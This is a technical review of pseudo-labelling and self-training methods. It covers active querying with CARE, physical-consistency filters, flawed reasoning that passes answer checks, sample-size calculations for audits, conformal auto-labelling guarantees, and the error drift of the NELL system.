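The distance is largest when the right answer nearly won the vote. It is zero when the vote is unanimous and wrong. Training on that pseudo-label doesn't change the model, and neither would training on the true label, since no answer would earn a reward. Buying labels by this measure therefore corrects errors where the model sometimes finds the right answer, but not its most confident errors.

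### Keep, ask or drop

Nobody can compute the distance before buying the label. CARE, the method Wang, Lu and colleagues propose, estimates it with two small classifiers. Their inputs are the model's internal activations, the lengths of the answers, the share of attempts that produced an answer, and how the answers split. CARE then sorts each batch of questions into three groups:

- *Keep.* The first classifier estimates the probability that the vote is right. The questions with the highest estimates keep their votes as pseudo-labels, and the estimate also sets how much weight each one has in training.
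- *Ask.* For the other questions, the second classifier estimates how many of the outvoted answers are right, which gives an expected distance. The questions with the largest expected distances get true labels, up to the budget.
- *Drop.* The remaining questions play no part in that training step.

The 4B model kept the votes on 25% of questions, and the budget covered true labels for another 20%. In a batch of 64 questions, 16 therefore keep their votes, about 13 get true labels and about 35 are dropped.

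Both classifiers learn from the true labels as they arrive, but after a short warm-up those labels come only from questions the first classifier rated as unreliable. Nobody checks the votes it keeps, just as nobody checks the confident predictions in uncertainty sampling.

The table compares ways of using the 20% budget. The mathematics scores are averages over six sets of competition problems, and the puzzle scores are averages over puzzles with three to eight characters. Except under CARE, every question without a true label kept its majority vote.

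| True labels | Mathematics, 1.7B | Mathematics, 4B | Mathematics, 8B | Puzzles, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 4.5 |
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 |
| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 29.6 |
| 20%, most uncertain votes | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 12.8 |
| 20%, largest true distance | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 71.4 |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 85.3 |
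| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 90.2 |

On mathematics, adding thousands of true labels helped very little when the questions were chosen at random or by uncertainty. The differences of less than a point could easily be noise, but CARE's lead is much larger. CARE even beat the method that used the true distances, which nobody could compute in practice. That method corrected the most damaging votes but still trained on the remaining wrong ones, whereas CARE dropped most of the questions it flagged as unreliable.

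Collecting true labels at random corrects few of the wrong votes. If the vote is wrong on 40 of 100 questions, 20 randomly chosen true labels correct about 8 of those errors. The model then trains on 20 true labels and 80 votes, about 32 of which are wrong.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then removed the pseudo-labels and trained only on the 20% of questions with true labels. Except for CARE, every method that obtained true labels did better this way, so on balance their pseudo-labels had done harm. Removing CARE's pseudo-labels lowered its score on all three models, so they had helped. Correct votes are therefore useful as extra training data if something separates them from the wrong ones.

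With 40% of the true labels, CARE matched full labelling on the 1.7B model. The researchers set the share of kept votes by hand for each model and task, and for the 1.7B model on the puzzles they set it to zero. Anyone using CARE in a new project would have to find this setting themselves.

### A physical check in place of human labels

Pseudo-labels can also be checked against a repeated physical measurement instead of an answer key, as in *Self-Validated Learning for Particle Separation* (Lösel, Barron and colleagues, 2025). The researchers crushed a small quartz sphere, sorted the fragments by size and scanned them with X-rays. A network then had to outline every particle in the three-dimensional image. This is difficult because the particles touch, and networks commonly merge neighbours into one particle or split one particle into several.

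They scanned each set of particles three times, and took the particles out, shuffled them and repacked them between scans. A correctly outlined particle should reappear with the same shape in another scan, although its position and its neighbours have changed. A false particle made of two touching fragments should not. A program looked for each outlined particle in the other scans in three steps:

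1. It selected particles whose volume was within 10% of the first one's.
2. Among these it picked the one whose surface points were most similarly distributed around the centre.
3. It rotated one shape until the two overlapped as much as possible, and accepted the match if the overlap score was high enough, typically at least 0.9.

The overlap score is 2|P ∩ Q| / (|P| + |Q|), where P and Q are the two sets of image points. It is 1 for identical shapes.

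To test the filter, Lösel and colleagues trained a network on about 200 checked large particles and had it outline the medium and small ones. One version of self-training used all the network's outlines as training data, while the other used only the matched ones. The table shows how many particles had a match after each round.

| Round | Medium, unfiltered | Medium, filtered | Small, unfiltered | Small, filtered |
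|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,773 | 2,773 | 19,914 | 19,914 |
| 2 | 2,854 | 2,942 | 6 | 42,473 |
| 3 | 2,844 | 2,981 | 248 | 46,795 |

Without the filter, the network almost completely lost its ability to separate small particles in a single round, but it separated medium particles almost as well as before. The quality of the first labels probably explains the difference. In their best run, which started from better labels, Lösel and colleagues identified 50,942 small particles and 3,057 medium ones. Compared with those counts, the first round here had found about 91% of the medium particles but only 39% of the small ones, so most of the unfiltered outlines of small particles were probably wrong.

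The comparison slightly favours the filtered version, which kept its matched particles and labelled only the rest, so its count could hardly fall. The unfiltered version relabelled everything each round. This difference can't explain a fall from 19,914 to 6.

The check works because shuffling changes the conditions that cause most of the errors, whereas mirroring an image digitally leaves the same particles touching. Errors that don't depend on a particle's neighbours can still pass the check. If the network splits a particle at an internal flaw in the same way in every scan, both halves match and enter training as whole particles. The filter also rejects some correct outlines, particularly of thin particles, where a small error at the surface greatly reduces the overlap. Lösel and colleagues suggest sending unmatched particles to experts, which would turn the filter's rejections into queries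 for active learning.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A filter that checks only the final answer accepts any solution with the correct answer, even if the reasoning is invalid. On five-way multiple-choice questions, a guess is right 20% of the time. Suppose a model can properly solve 40 of 100 such questions and guesses on the other 60. About 12 guesses will be correct, so 12 of the 52 solutions that pass, or 23%, contain no valid reasoning. If the model gets ten attempts at each question and the system keeps one correct solution, about 54 of the 60 guessed questions will pass, and 57% of the solutions kept will contain no valid reasoning.

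When Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied answers to enlarge the training set, right answers with wrong reasoning became much more common, and the resulting models were consistently worse. On addition, the model's written steps degenerated into nonsense. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that flawed steps led to the right answer more often on multiple-choice science questions than on competition problems with open answers.

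Open-ended questions make lucky guesses less likely, but a model can still reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions whose final answers were right, and found flawed reasoning with every model, dataset and sampling method they tried, and more of it on harder problems. They warn that self-improvement methods that filter by final answer train on these solutions, so models may learn answers instead of ways to reach them.

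Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, tested leading models of that year on 32 problems that a smaller model had answered correctly only through faulty reasoning. GPT-5 answered 29 correctly, 4 of them with flawed reasoning (14%). The share with flawed reasoning was 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro (30%), 11 of 26 for Claude 4 Sonnet (42%) and 12 of 25 for o4-mini (48%). The problems were selected for being prone to this error, so the rates on ordinary problems should be lower.

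Some flaws were minor, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. The most worrying were "miracle steps", where a solution makes no progress and then jumps to the right answer. Mang and colleagues suspect the model had memorised some answers. When they asked it for an answer without any working, the right one was among its 64 most likely answers for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws.

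A program can check reasoning when the problems are artificial. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on generated word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step must use. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and all the worked solutions were valid.

| Operations in the test problem | Right answers out of 4,096 | Right answers with invalid steps |
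|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 31.6% |

At 23 operations, a filter on final answers would remove 1,720 wrong solutions but let through 750 invalid ones. Just over half of those 750 had no errors in format or arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, which is easy to miss on a quick reading.

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately corrupted solutions, which gives some idea of the harm. Scrambling only the first 10% of each solution's sentences (rounded up) hardly changed accuracy, even on problems harder than those in training. A model trained with each problem paired with the solution to a different problem still answered 82% of problems correctly at the training difficulty, compared with 88% for a model trained without any solutions. On problems with 20 operations, the model trained on mismatched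 solutions scored 16.5%, about what it would get by always answering zero, while the model trained on valid solutions scored 83.3%. A test at the same difficulty as the training data would therefore miss most of the damage. Solutions that pass a real filter are much less corrupted, so the loss should be smaller.

One remedy is to check the reasoning too. Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a marking guide for each problem and trained a smaller model to score solutions from 0 to 10 against it. Using these scores as the reward, instead of the correctness of the final answer, cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. The share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one sound, correct solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Gemini wrote the guides, supplied the training scores and judged the results, though its judgements agreed well with those of human experts. Of the solutions the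 scoring model gave full marks, 17.6% were still flawed. Filtering this way checks more of each solution, but it replaces a trusted check of the final answer with the judgement of a model that can be wrong.

*EpiCaR* (2026) reports that STaR, which filters by answer, often makes a model's calibration worse. A plausible reason is that STaR trains only on answers that turned out to be right, so training includes no examples where the model should have been unsure. An active-learning loop that uses the model's confidence to choose its queries could then query the wrong examples.

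### Faulty references

The trusted answer may itself be wrong. Zelikman and colleagues give an example from CommonsenseQA in which Billy buys coffee and waits for his wife to arrive from France. The possible locations include an airport and a train station, but the dataset counts only the train station as correct. A filter would reject every solution that argues for the airport. Hints make this worse, because the system tells the model the official answer and then trains it on whatever justification it writes.

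Researchers disagree about how much such errors matter. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, with measurable losses at 20% to 30%. With half the references wrong, several improved training algorithms still scored 3.1% to 7.3% below the standard algorithm with clean references. But Rahman and colleagues found that with up to 30% of references wrong, results in most settings stayed close to those with clean references.

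These findings may be closer than they sound, since performance can drop by a "measurable" amount and still be "close to" the original. Rahman and colleagues also found that tolerance for wrong references depended on the subject. Their Qwen models were robust in mathematics and science but got worse on graph problems when half the references were wrong.

The kind of error in a reference should matter too. If a reference is wrong at random, the model's answers will rarely match it, so a filter usually discards the question. A reference with the same mistake as the model does more harm, because the filter then accepts the mistake and rejects the correct answers. This can happen when people and models tend to make the same mistake, or when another model wrote the references.

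The program that compares answers can also fail. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) notes that rule-based checkers can reject an answer equivalent to the reference, such as 0.5 when the reference is ½, and that superficial cues can sway models used as judges. It recommends that researchers report the checker's version and known failures along with the data. Code can also pass tests by returning stored outputs instead of computing them.

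### A shift towards easy examples

Even a perfect filter changes the mix of examples. Suppose a pool has 600 easy questions, which the model gets right 90% of the time, and 400 hard ones, which it gets right 20% of the time. The filter keeps 540 easy examples and 80 hard ones. All 620 labels are correct, but hard questions make up only 13% of them, compared with 40% of the pool. If a third of the solutions kept for hard questions contain invalid reasoning, a rate similar to the highest that Puduppully and colleagues measured, hard questions with sound solutions make up less than 9% of the training data.

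Repeated attempts reduce the imbalance. If the model tries each question four times and the system keeps one correct solution per question, it keeps almost all 600 easy questions and about 236 hard ones, so hard questions make up 28% of the kept set. But more attempts also give flawed solutions, which are most common on hard questions, more chances to pass. Giving each hard example 4.5 times the weight of an easy one would restore the original proportions, but this requires knowing which questions are hard, and the 80 hard questions that passed are probably the easiest of the 400.

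The imbalance can shrink by itself if learning the easy cases helps the model handle the hard ones. For example, a network trained on about 200 large quartz particles could outline 19,914 small ones, and training on the matched ones let it find more than twice as many. STaR's model likewise moved from shorter sums to longer ones.

Removing wrong pseudo-labels won't correct a classifier if the easy examples support a wrong rule for the hard ones. For example, if a classifier mistakes white dogs for cats, a filter that uses the true labels would reject every "cat" pseudo-label on a white dog, so the error could no longer reinforce itself. But no white dogs would enter the training set either, and the remaining black dogs and white cats would still support the rule that white animals are cats. Correcting that rule requires adding the true labels of the rejected examples or asking people to label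 them.

CARE may also lose some hard questions, since it tends to drop those where every attempt is predicted to be wrong. With the 4B model, its remaining gap to full labelling was largest on the harder tests. The model scored 14.8% on AIME 2024 with CARE and 22.2% with all true labels, compared with 80.2% and 83.8% on the easier MATH-500. The 8B model showed no such pattern, and scored 24.8% on AIME 2024 with either method. A stronger model gets at least one right answer on more of the hard questions, so there are fewer questions where a true label can't help.

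## Methods that check only a sample of the pseudo-labels

Ground-truth filtering needs a trusted answer or test for every example, and most projects have neither. People can instead audit a random sample of the pseudo-labels. The audit can give an upper limit on how many of the unchecked labels are wrong, but it doesn't show which ones.

### How many labels to check

If 2% of the pseudo-labels are wrong, the probability that 149 randomly chosen labels are all correct is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or 4.9%. So if people check 149 random labels and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all the labels are wrong. A set of pseudo-labels with a 4% error rate, about what Elezi and colleagues measured at a threshold of 99%, would pass this audit only 0.2% of the time.

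The number of pseudo-labels hardly matters, so 149 checks serve for 6,000 labels or 6 million. A stricter limit costs more. It takes 299 checks without an error to rule out an error rate of 1%, and 598 to rule out 0.5%. The number also grows if the checks turn up errors:

| Errors found | Checks needed for 95% confidence that fewer than 2% are wrong | Share wrong in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 0% |
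| 1 | 236 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 313 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 386 | 0.8% |
| 5 | 523 | 1.0% |

The team has to fix the sample size in advance. If it checks 149 labels, finds one error and then continues to 236, it has two chances to pass. With a true error rate of 2%, this raises the probability of passing from 4.9% to 7.5%.

An audit also puts an upper limit only on the average error rate. Suppose 6,000 pseudo-labels include 30 white dogs, all labelled as cats, and no other errors. The error rate is 0.5%, and a sample of 149 contains none of the dogs 47% of the time. The auditor would then correctly conclude that fewer than 2% of the labels are wrong, even though every white dog is mislabelled. Auditing ten classes separately would take 1,490 checks and could still miss the dogs, because they are only part of a class.

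### Threshold-based auto-labelling

A sample of true labels can also help to choose the confidence threshold. Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling*, analyse a procedure of this kind that they modelled on commercial labelling services:

1. People label a random starting set for training and a separate random validation set.
2. A model trains on the human labels in the training set.
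3. The system measures the model's error on the validation examples above each possible threshold. It ignores thresholds with too few validation examples above them.
4. It picks the lowest threshold at which the measured error, plus a safety margin, is no higher than a target such as 5%.
5. The model labels every pool example above that threshold. These examples leave the pool, and the validation examples above the threshold leave the validation set, so that the two still resemble each other.
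6. People label some of the remaining uncertain examples, which join the training set, and the loop returns to step 2.

The safety margin matters because a small sample gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. If 100 validation examples lie above a threshold and three are wrong, the measured rate is 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7.6%.

Unlike self-labelling, this procedure never trains on the model's labels while the loop runs. A wrong label therefore can't reinforce itself from one round to the next, though it still ends up in the finished dataset.

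Even a poor model can label a lot of data this way. In one test, the two classes lay on two concentric circles and the model could separate them only with a straight line, so its error was at least 50%. One model trained by active learning, with a threshold applied, labelled about 25% of the pool. The full procedure labelled nearly all of it with an error under 1%, because each round's model only has to be reliable on part of the data still unlabelled.

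The drawback is the number of validation labels needed. Vishwakarma and colleagues prove that a number proportional to 1/ε² in each round is enough to keep the true error within ε of the measured one, so halving ε quadruples the number. They also show that this number can't be reduced much, because with too few validation labels the true error exceeds the measured one by more than ε at least a quarter of the time. The minimum number is also proportional to the variance of the errors, which is small when errors are rare. That is why 149 checks can be enough for an audit that finds no errors.

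Their experiments compared the procedure with and without the safety margin. The table shows the error among the model's labels and, in brackets, the share of the pool it labelled.

| Data and target error | Validation labels | Without margin | With margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial points, 1% | 100 | 3.1% (71%) | 3.1% (71%) |
| | 800 | 1.6% (96%) | 1.1% (96%) |
| | 2,000 | 1.3% (97%) | 0.5% (97%) |
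| Film reviews, 5% | 200 | 4.8% (83%) | 2.3% (68%) |
| | 1,000 | 4.7% (93%) | 1.6% (70%) |
| Photographs in 200 classes, 10% | 2,000 | no labels | no labels |
| | 6,000 | 14.2% (17%) | 10.6% (10%) |
| | 10,000 | 13.4% (44%) | 9.0% (32%) |

Without the margin, the error on the photographs stayed above the target even with 10,000 validation labels, as many as the model had for training. The system set a separate threshold for each class, so 10,000 labels gave it only about 50 per class. On the film reviews the margin wasn't needed, and it reduced coverage by 15 to 27 points, depending on the number of validation labels.

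### Amazon's procedure

Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth, a labelling service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), follows nearly the same steps. According to AWS's *Automate data labeling*, the service sends a random sample of the data to human workers and splits their labels into a training set and a validation set. The validation set is 20% of the whole dataset if there are fewer than 5,000 items to label, and 10% if there are more. In each round the service uses the validation set to find a confidence threshold, labels the items whose confidence is above it, sends low-confidence items to workers and updates the model with the new human labels.

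For image and text classification, the service sets its confidence threshold so that the expected accuracy of its labels is at least 95%, a figure customers can't change. AWS defines accuracy as agreement with the labels that human workers would give, so a mistake that workers and the model share counts as correct. The documentation doesn't state a confidence level for the expected accuracy. AWS has closed the service to new customers.

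In a worked example from AWS, people drew boxes around objects in 608 of 1,000 images and the model labelled the other 392. This cost $189.44, 27% less than the $260 for human labels alone. The model labelled 365 of the images in the fifth round, after training on 400 human-labelled images. Another 200 human-labelled images, a third of the total at that point, were held out for validation and served only to set the threshold.

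A customer who trains a new model on the finished dataset is training on pseudo-labels. AWS advises customers to test the labelling model on a representative subset of the labelled data before using it themselves. If that subset includes automatic labels, the test will count the model's own confident errors as correct.

### Guarantees for the accepted labels

*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduced Conformal Labeling, which guarantees a limit on the false labelling rate, the expected share of wrong labels among those it accepts. The method works with any fixed model and any confidence score. It needs a small calibration set of examples with true labels, and it assumes that these and the examples to be labelled are drawn independently from the same source. A random sample of the pool meets this condition.

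The method uses the model's mistakes on the calibration set to estimate how many mistakes lie above a possible threshold. Apart from small corrections, it accepts the j most confident labels if

p · (n₀/n) · m / j ≤ α

Here m is the number of labels to judge, n the size of the calibration set, n₀ the number of calibration examples the model got wrong, and p the share of those mistakes that are above the threshold. The target rate is α. The product p · (n₀/n) · m estimates how many of the m labels are wrong but above the threshold.

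Suppose the model mislabels 200 of 1,000 calibration examples, and ten of those mistakes are above the threshold. Then p is 10/200 = 5%, and the expected number of wrong labels above the threshold among 10,000 new ones is 0.05 · 0.2 · 10,000 = 100. The estimated error rate is therefore 5% if 2,000 labels are above the threshold and 10% if only 1,000 are. The method accepts the largest set of labels whose estimated error rate is within the target.

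Huang and colleagues tested it on images, multiple-choice questions and mathematics problems, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The image and multiple-choice tests used 1,000 calibration examples.

| Test and model | Target | Wrong among all labels | Labels accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 10% | 22.9% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 10% | 40.4% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
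| Medical questions, Qwen3-32B | 10% | 33.4% | 38.3% | 9.9% |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 5% | 5.2% | 94.9% | 4.7% |
| Hardest MATH problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 5% | 6.0% | 51.3% | 4.7% |

The average error among accepted labels was within the target in every case, even for a model that was wrong on 40% of images. When the model or the confidence score is weak, the method accepts fewer labels.

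The guarantee covers the average over many repetitions, so a single project can exceed the target error rate. Results varied much more from run to run with 100 calibration examples than with 500, and increasing to 1,000 made little further difference. The guarantee also doesn't limit where the errors occur. If the method accepts 7,000 labels at a 10% target, about 700 may be wrong, and all could be the same mistake. Huang and colleagues offer a version that controls the rate separately within each group, but someone has to define the groups first.

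*Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) presents a method that limits errors across the whole finished dataset, including the human labels, which it treats as correct. People label all the examples on which the model's uncertainty is above a cut-off, and the method chooses the cut-off so that, with 95% probability, at most 5% of the dataset is wrong. In a test on classifying news articles by political leaning, the method accepted GPT-4o's labels for only about 14% of the articles. Since 5% of the dataset is 36% of that share, up to 36% of the accepted labels could have been wrong without breaking the guarantee. Anyone who wants to train on the model's labels alone therefore needs a limit on the error rate among the accepted labels.

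Across five labelling tasks with fixed categories, this method saved 14% to 60% of the human labels. A fixed rule of accepting every answer with a stated uncertainty below 10% was less dependable. It left 3.0% of the labels wrong on political leaning but 10.1% wrong on whether headlines treat global warming as a serious concern.

### Queried examples are not a random sample

An active-learning project can't reuse its human labels from uncertainty sampling for an audit or a calibration set, because nearly all of them are on examples below the confidence threshold.

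*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of sample can matter. The researchers estimated the share of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 training data from how often a model disagreed with the labels of held-out images. The estimates were 0.6 to 3.9 percentage points too high when the held-out images resembled the rest of the data, and 13 to 19 points too high when the researchers added visual noise to the held-out images, although the training labels hadn't changed.

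Candès and colleagues allow unequal sampling if the probability of choosing each example is known. If a rule checks uncertain examples with probability 50% and confident ones with probability 5%, each error among the uncertain ones counts twice and each error among the confident ones counts 20 times. This weighting corrects the bias, but a few heavily weighted errors make the estimate less precise. It doesn't work for a rule that always picks the least confident examples, because the confident ones then have no chance of being checked.

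### A threshold chosen on its own test data

A system that tries many thresholds on one validation set tends to choose one whose measured error is lower than its true error. Suppose the target error is 2%, the true error above each of five thresholds is 3%, and each has 100 validation examples above it. Each threshold then has a 42% chance of passing, with at most two errors among its 100 examples. If the five estimates were independent, at least one would pass 93% of the time. Real thresholds share most of their validation examples, so the figure would be lower, but still above 42%.

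The safety margin of Vishwakarma and colleagues counteracts this problem. Candès and colleagues avoid it by limiting the number of errors as a share of the whole dataset, which never falls as the cut-off loosens. Their method adjusts a single cut-off and stops at the first point where its upper estimate of this share exceeds the limit. It goes too far only if it underestimates the errors at the point where the true share first exceeds the limit, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many cut-offs it tries. This argument doesn't apply to the error rate among accepted labels, which can rise or fall as the cut-off changes. A project that tunes its cut-off by hand can instead check a fresh random sample of the accepted labels afterwards.

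### A model that changes every round

The result from an audit or calibration set applies only to the labels of the model that was checked. After retraining, the new model gives some examples different labels and confidences, so the old result may not hold for the new labels. The problem is worse if the calibration examples were added to the training set, because the model may have memorised their labels and would then look more accurate than it is.

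*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents CARED, a method for labelling cells in microscope images of tissue. The mix and appearance of cells change as the work moves across a slide, so CARED audits continuously. For each cell, it lists every cell type whose score is high enough compared with recently audited cells of that type. If the list has at most one type, the cell gets an automatic label. Otherwise, an expert decides the label later.

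An expert also checks a random sample of every batch, 10% in the main experiments, to measure how often the lists leave out the true type. If this happens more often than the target allows, the method loosens the requirement for including a type, so the lists grow longer and fewer cells get automatic labels.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for every cell type, the share of unaudited cells with a wrong automatic label stays within the target in the long run. The proof requires only that each batch's predictions are fixed before the random sample is drawn, so the data and the model can change. In tests on about 315,000 cells from three tissues, the error stayed below the 10% target while up to 70% of cells needed no expert.

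The target is for wrong labels as a share of all cells, including those without an automatic label, so if 70% of cells get automatic labels, as many as 14% of those labels could be wrong. The guarantee also does not apply right away. In the pancreas slide, hormone-producing cells made up 2% of about 103,000 cells, so a 10% audit would check only about 200 of them in the whole project.

In principle, the proof covers a model that retrains on its own accepted labels. If such a model collapsed, the audits would reveal more errors and the method would accept fewer labels. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, since they never trained the cell-recognition model on the accepted labels.

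### Finding wrong labels without a trusted sample

Some methods look for wrong labels using only the training data. *Confident learning* is the best known. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) explains that confident learning treats an example as mislabelled if a model trained on other data confidently predicts a different class. Researchers split the dataset into, say, four parts, train a model on three and use it to predict the labels in the fourth.

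This works if most similar examples have correct labels. If a model has labelled all 30 white dogs in a pool as cats, any three of the four parts contain about 22 of them. A model trained on those parts learns to label white dogs as cats, so it gives the white dogs in the fourth part the same wrong label.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, found this weakness in a collection of 400,000 scanned documents. Confident learning estimated that 2% to 6% of labels were wrong, but a review of every document found about 10.5%. They attribute the gap to systematic errors, which models learn and repeat with confidence. The error rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters.

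Language models also make systematic errors. *Calibrating Pre-trained Language Classifiers on LLM-generated Noisy Labels via Iterative Refinement* (2025) found that these errors follow relationships between classes, unlike the random errors that researchers often add to test data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) cites a benchmark on which real label errors, including those of language models, were considerably harder to handle than simulated ones.

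The *label-swap audit* of Li and colleagues needs only a trained model and its training data. A network eventually fits its wrong labels, and its predictions then agree with them, so the audit instead computes the gradient for each example's label. This gradient shrinks towards zero as the network fits the label, so the audit divides out its size and keeps its pattern, which shows which weights would change most.

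The label-swap audit then averages the patterns of all examples with the same label. It relabels each example as the most similar other class and flags the original label as wrong if the example's pattern fits better with the new label. In one test on CIFAR-10, people had mislabelled 39.4% of the images and the network had fitted nearly all of those labels. Comparing the network's predictions with the labels suggested an error rate of 0.6%. The audit flagged 28.9% of the images, and 97% of those flags were correct. Training a new network without the flagged images raised test accuracy from 72.1% to 89.1%.

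Across 11 image tests, the label-swap audit and confident learning were about equally good at ranking wrong labels above right ones. Confident learning estimated the error rate more accurately, but a larger share of the labels the audit flagged were actually wrong. The audit took 14 seconds for 5,000 images, while training confident learning's four extra models took about 23 minutes.

The audit is weaker on errors between similar classes. On a set of images in 100 classes, it found 54% of wrong labels when the true and assigned classes were in different broad categories, but only 28% when they were in the same one. It also did worse on text. On news articles with 37.4% wrong labels, it flagged at most 1% of the examples when the model was RoBERTa. Li and colleagues present the share of flagged examples as a lower limit on the error rate, but on pairs of questions with a true error rate of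 38.8%, that share ranged from 2.3% to 46.7% over five runs.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Larson and Leach tested these methods on labels that the same model had produced. Li and colleagues used human mistakes, labels from web pages and errors they added themselves. A model's own mistakes are probably harder to find. If a model labels a white dog as a cat because it relies on colour, the dog's gradient may already resemble a cat's.

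*Is your noise correction noisy?* (2022) tested whether a network's wrong pseudo-labels can be detected from its loss, its confidence and the entropy of its predictions. The researchers corrupted 40% of the labels in a set of photographs, and the network replaced the labels it judged wrong with its own guesses. All three measures picked out correct guesses about equally well, but wrong guesses became harder to detect as training continued and confirmation bias grew.

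*DMT* (2020) argues that a model can't correct itself, except by ignoring its uncertain predictions, and proposes adding a second model that is different enough to make different confident mistakes. Measuring how much the two models' mistakes differ on a particular pool requires trusted labels, because the models also agree when they make the same mistake.

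## Records of systems that kept learning from their own labels

In laboratory experiments, researchers know the true labels and can score a model after every round. Operators of a system that runs for months on new data don't have the true labels, but they can check a random sample of the system's labels from each period and trace individual mistakes to their source. They can rarely tell why accuracy changed, because the system usually runs only once, with no second copy under different conditions for comparison.

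### The Never-Ending Language Learner

In January 2010 a group led by Tom Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University started the Never-Ending Language Learner, or NELL. The program extracted facts from web pages around the clock and trained on the ones it accepted. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes its first 67 days.

Some of the facts put a phrase in a category, such as Pittsburgh in cities. Others linked two phrases, such as an athlete and a team. People defined 123 categories and 55 relations and supplied 10 to 15 examples of each. NELL then went through about one iteration a day:

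1. Four components proposed new facts. One used wording that often surrounds known examples, such as "mayor of X". Another used web lists and tables that contain known examples. A third judged a phrase by its own words and spelling, and the last inferred relations from other relations.
2. A proposed fact became a "belief" if one component gave it a confidence above 0.9, or if several components proposed it with lower confidence.
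3. The components retrained on all the beliefs.

The beliefs were therefore pseudo-labels, and this version of NELL never withdrew one.

The NELL component that used surrounding wording calculated its confidence in a fact as 1 − 0.5ᶜ, where c is the number of accepted text patterns that pointed to the fact. Four patterns gave 0.94, enough to pass the threshold. The formula treats each pattern as an independent check that is wrong half the time, so it would count patterns that NELL had learned from the same wrong belief as separate evidence.

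Carlson and colleagues divided the 66 iterations into three periods, and people judged 100 randomly chosen beliefs from each. The last column is the estimated number of errors in each period, calculated by multiplying the sample's error rate by the total number of beliefs from that period.

| Iterations | New beliefs | Correct in the sample | Estimated wrong beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 8,900 |
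| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 32,700 |

A sample of 100 has a margin of error of up to about ten points, so the fall from 90% to 57% is far too large to be chance. Carlson and colleagues attribute it to the system finding the easiest facts first and to some mistakes leading to others. The figures can't separate these causes, but running a copy that stopped retraining after iteration 22 and kept extracting facts would have helped.

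The decline was very uneven across categories. Carlson and colleagues randomly chose seven categories and seven relations and had people judge 25 beliefs from each period. The table shows six of these 14 categories and relations.

| Category or relation | Correct, iterations 1–22 | Correct, iterations 45–66 | New beliefs, iterations 1–22 | New beliefs, iterations 45–66 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card games | 40% | 0% | 584 | 2,472 |
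| Product types | 28% | 20% | 35 | 195 |
| Trophies won by teams | 88% | 44% | 119 | 174 |
| Cities | 92% | 96% | 4,311 | 1,002 |
| Magazines | 96% | 80% | 1,235 | 664 |
| Record labels | 100% | 100% | 1,384 | 748 |

Casino spam added entries such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list" to NELL's card games category. Weighted by number of new beliefs, the accuracy of the 14 categories and relations in this group fell from 92% to 59%, close to the overall decline. Without card games, it fell only from 95% to 89%. Card games rose from 5% of the group's new beliefs to 34% because NELL was running out of new cities and record labels while casino spam kept growing. The group covers only 14 of 178 categories and relations, so other bad categories may have mattered as much overall.

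### One wrong belief leads to others

NELL's designers wanted its four components to make unrelated errors, so that agreement between two of them would be strong evidence. Carlson and colleagues describe a case where this failed. NELL had correctly labelled cookies as baked goods. From web pages about browser settings, one component then learned that "X are enabled in" indicated a baked good, and it proposed "persistent cookies". Another component gave high confidence to any phrase ending in "cookies". Because the two agreed, NELL labelled "persistent cookies" as a baked good. Both components had relied on the earlier label for cookies, so their agreement added little evidence.

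The blog Moral Machines (2010) reproduces a New York Times account in which NELL classified "Internet cookies" as a baked good. Because NELL had read the sentence "I deleted my Internet cookies", it then took "I deleted my files" as evidence that files were baked goods too. Mitchell called the result an "avalanche of mistakes", corrected the first error and restarted learning in that category.

The category of emotions drifted more gradually. In *Never Ending Learning* (Mitchell, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010), its earliest members include shame, guilt and regret, and its earliest text patterns include "tears of" and "heart filled with". After 100 iterations the category had 2,636 members and 490 patterns. The newest members included "policy relevance" and "split personality", and one of the newest patterns was "browser with JavaScript".

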